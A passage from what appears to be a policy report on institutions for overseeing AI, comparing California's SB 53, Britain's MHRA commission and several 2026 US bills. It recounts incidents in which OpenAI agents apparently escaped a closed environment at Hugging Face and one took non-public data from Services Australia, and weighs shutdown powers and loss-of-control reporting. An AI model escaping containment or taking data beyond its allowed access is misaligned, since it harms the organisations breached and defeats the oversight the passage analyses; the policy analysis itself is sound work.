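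- Every company would need a verified plan for containing and shutting down its models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls the shutdown power a kill switch. The power revives part of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. It would be useful only if someone learned of the danger in time, which did not happen at Services Australia.

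Newsom's September order also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws could help prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face review, in which OpenAI chose the dates and questions that outside investigators could examine. The standards would be much weaker if a developer could still choose its own auditor and limit the scope of the audit.

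The November recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report on SB 53, has joined California's emergency office, giving a standing body expertise that it might otherwise lack. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the same report and co-led the 2025 working group that advised the state, now works at Anthropic. His move shows how hard it is to keep the small group of AI policy specialists separate from the companies they advise governments about.

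### Britain's commission on AI in healthcare

Britain's temporary commission on medical AI was set up to advise an existing permanent regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which is responsible for the safety of medical devices in Britain, including those that use AI. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), besides advising on devices, the commission considered who is accountable when AI is used, how clinicians should work with it and how hospitals should manage it. The commission issued a public call for evidence, held public discussions and sought out groups that such exercises often miss.

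It published its report, with 44 recommendations, on 10 September 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). The recommendations were meant to give the MHRA and the government the basis for a regulatory framework that would change with the technology.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations less than four weeks later. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) names the first priorities and gives initial next steps for every recommendation. This is a much faster and fuller reply than most British inquiries receive. But ministers had asked for the advice and wanted the health service to use more AI, so they probably welcomed much of it. Accepting recommendations is also easier than carrying them out, which will depend on whether the MHRA has the money and staff. Parliament still has no dedicated body to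 check the MHRA's progress.

### Rules with a date for review

A permanent body can also let its rules go out of date. One remedy is a legal requirement to review them at set intervals. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, investigated how often American regulators did this. They found 32 initiatives that were supposed to lead to the revision of existing rules, most of them in health, safety or the environment. They then checked which ones had both a prior commitment to reconsider the policy and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

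Only five of the 32 passed. In six of the rejected cases, agencies had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any had taken place. Some other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence. The car-safety regulator, NHTSA, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which those studies had led it to adjust a rule.

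The best example was air pollution regulation. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on the main air pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks their summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after this check. This separation makes it harder for officials to adjust the science to suit the decision they want.

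These reviews changed how the EPA thought about soot and dust. Early limits covered all particles floating in the air. Research then showed that smaller particles did more harm, so the agency moved its limit to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added one for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to fill gaps in the evidence before the next reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and that particle controls accounted for 90% of that share, or about two-thirds of the total.

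Even this programme missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered the EPA to proceed. A review date may therefore need someone outside the agency to enforce it. The survey was informal and may have missed good programmes that nobody mentioned. But two of the other programmes that passed were aircraft safety and drug safety, fields in which permanent bodies collect evidence continuously, which makes a scheduled review much easier to carry out.

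SB 53 contains a partial version of scheduled review. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that determines which models the law covers, but the department cannot make the changes itself. Incident reports could supply new evidence for these reviews, but the reporting threshold is high, so the department may receive very few. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would grow about tenfold between annual reviews, so a law might also require a review after any serious incident.

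### A comparison of four kinds of institution

In *AI in Criminal Justice*, a Stanford Law School team (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) asked which existing kinds of American public body could best oversee AI used by police, prosecutors and courts. They judged four models on six criteria: how easy the body is to start, its expertise, its openness to the public, its stability, its influence on policy and how quickly it responds to change.

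| Model | Examples | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | National Commission on Forensic Science | Quick to create; brings in many groups; open to the public | Easy to end; can only advise |
| Agency serving the legislature | Government Accountability Office; Office of Technology Assessment | Deep analysis by permanent staff | Often slow; far from daily practice |
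| Sentencing commission | Federal, North Carolina and Minnesota commissions | Expert staff, stability and regular revision of guidelines | Needs a statute and steady funding; narrow remit |
| Congressional committee | A new judiciary subcommittee; Joint Committee on Taxation | Subcommittees start quickly and can draft laws | Subcommittees have few technical staff and can disappear with a new Congress |

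No model did well on every criterion. Sentencing commissions, which write guidelines for judges, came closest. Their members come from across the justice system, and they have permanent researchers and use data on actual sentences to revise their guidelines. Minnesota's guidelines are legally binding. The federal commission can update its guidelines every year.

Astrachan and colleagues concluded that lasting oversight of AI needs a permanent body that combines features of several institutional models. They wanted representative members to make the decisions and a permanent technical staff to test systems and monitor them in use. They also thought a body without binding powers could have influence if agencies had to reply to its advice or if government grants depended on following it.

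Two advisory committees support this last point. The forensic science commission closed after four years. A committee that advises the FBI on criminal records and other shared databases has lasted more than 25 years, and the FBI has reportedly adopted over 96% of its recommendations. Astrachan and colleagues attribute its success to close links with the people who carry out its advice. But a committee that works so closely with an agency may avoid proposals the agency would reject, which would also produce a high adoption rate.

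The comparison is a set of reasoned judgments by a student research team, and it covers only criminal justice. The criteria also favour its conclusion, since stability is one of the six and a permanent body has an advantage there. None of the criteria measures how many failures a body finds or corrects.

### Proposals before the United States

Some American proposals for AI oversight in 2026 would require companies to report failures, others would set up investigations of those failures, and one would create a commission to decide what Congress should do next.

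| Proposal | Powers | Independence | Trigger | Near misses | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's AI commission | Advises Congress | Bipartisan; legislators, former officials, companies and outside experts | None needed | Could study them | Initial report after six months |
| Markey's investigation board | Subpoenas; reviews incidents without assigning fault | Five members confirmed by the Senate, at most three from one party | AI-led hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure | Included | Standing, with five-year terms |
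| AI Incident Reporting Act | Requires reports within seven days | Part of the Commerce Department | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Depends on thresholds the department sets | Standing duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires reports within 72 hours and audits; allows emergency suspension | Run by an official whom the commerce secretary appoints | Stolen weights, deception, loss of control or catastrophic harm | Some, because three of the four triggers require no injury | Standing duty |

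Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, argues for a one-time commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), saying that Congress is unprepared and that AI developers themselves are asking for regulation. Her commission would consider the government's role, the duties of developers and their customers, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. She wants Congress to start at once so that its newly elected members can act on the findings in the spring of 2027. In the meantime, she would require independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review.

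Baird cites as precedents a post-Cold War commission on the intelligence agencies and the 9/11 Commission. Tama rated the 9/11 Commission far more influential. Baird also points to a private task force she helped lead at the Markle Foundation, a non-profit, after the September 2001 attacks. The task force took six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to adopt it before the 9/11 Commission reported. This is evidence that six months can be enough, although Baird is describing her own organisation's success.

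The main difficulty with Baird's proposal is the timetable. Setting up the commission could use most of its six months, whereas the Markle task force did not have to wait for Congress to create it. The proposal also includes AI developers among the members, who know the technology best but would be advising Congress on their own obligations. As of late October 2026, her plan had appeared as an article but had not become a bill.

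Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. He argues that the public learns about AI break-ins piecemeal because companies have "little incentive to disclose their failures". As Johnson describes it, the board would have its own engineers and digital forensic experts. It would investigate the causes of particular incidents and look for weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation. It closely resembles the NTSB in these respects.

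The board's trigger for investigations is narrower than the NTSB's. It would exclude a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and biased hiring software, because neither is a hack. *Trump v. Slaughter* also leaves uncertain whether the board's members would be protected from dismissal.

In November, during a run of technology outages, a bipartisan bill proposed a board to review both cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that legislators also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A statute would give such a board a firmer legal basis than the Cyber Safety Review Board had, but the board would also need subpoena power and the freedom to choose its own cases.

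Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a simpler bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Moran wants AI to flourish, but he argues that the government needs information to act quickly when a powerful system goes wrong. The Commerce Department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would choose which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It could adjust the rules as AI changes, but companies could press for thresholds that exclude most incidents.

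The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it would require developers to report losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. Larger developers would also need an annual independent audit. If the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days.

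The bill would give the department reports but no investigators, subpoena power or money, and the official in charge would have no fixed term. Obernolte has long wanted one national standard instead of separate state laws, and the bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would affect SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and probably parts of California's November recommendations. If a court later struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might survive, leaving neither federal duties nor state rules in place. According to the text published by the California Legislature, SB 53 handles overlap by letting the state's emergency office recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict.

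Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed an independent federal agency for AI. An agency that could make rules and order repairs could act on its own findings, unlike the proposed commission and boards. But after *Slaughter*, Congress could not protect the agency's leaders from dismissal by the president.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

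### Testing two bills on the Australian breach

The breach at Services Australia shows what the FRONTIER Act and Markey's board would add. OpenAI's agent took non-public data on 19 June 2026. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency until 10 September.

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, OpenAI might have had to report the breach to the Commerce Department by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Services Australia. That depends on whether the breach counted as a loss of control. At Hugging Face, the agents had escaped from an environment meant to be closed. The Australian agent already had internet access for its research, so OpenAI could argue that it had misbehaved without escaping anyone's control. Under a narrow definition of loss of control, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach.

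Even a prompt report might have contained little more than the date of the incident, the reason it qualified and whether the model was being used internally. The department could not have demanded the agent's logs. Australia would have benefited only if American officials had passed on the warning, so a reporting law for AI also needs a rule for notifying victims abroad.

Markey's board, by contrast, could have obtained the logs but might not have had jurisdiction. Services Australia is not an American federal system, and the bill's reference to critical infrastructure might not extend to other countries. The provision on near misses would not have helped, because the agent succeeded.

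The US government treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so the board might still have opened an investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face in late July. It could then have demanded OpenAI's records of any other break-ins and learned about the Australian one in mid-August, when OpenAI did. It could also have asked why OpenAI waited 29 days to tell the victim.

Neither bill would have helped anyone detect the breach sooner, because detection depended on monitoring at OpenAI and Services Australia. A commission on Baird's timetable might have missed the case. If it had started on 1 January 2026, its initial report would have been due on 1 July, six weeks before OpenAI learned of the breach.
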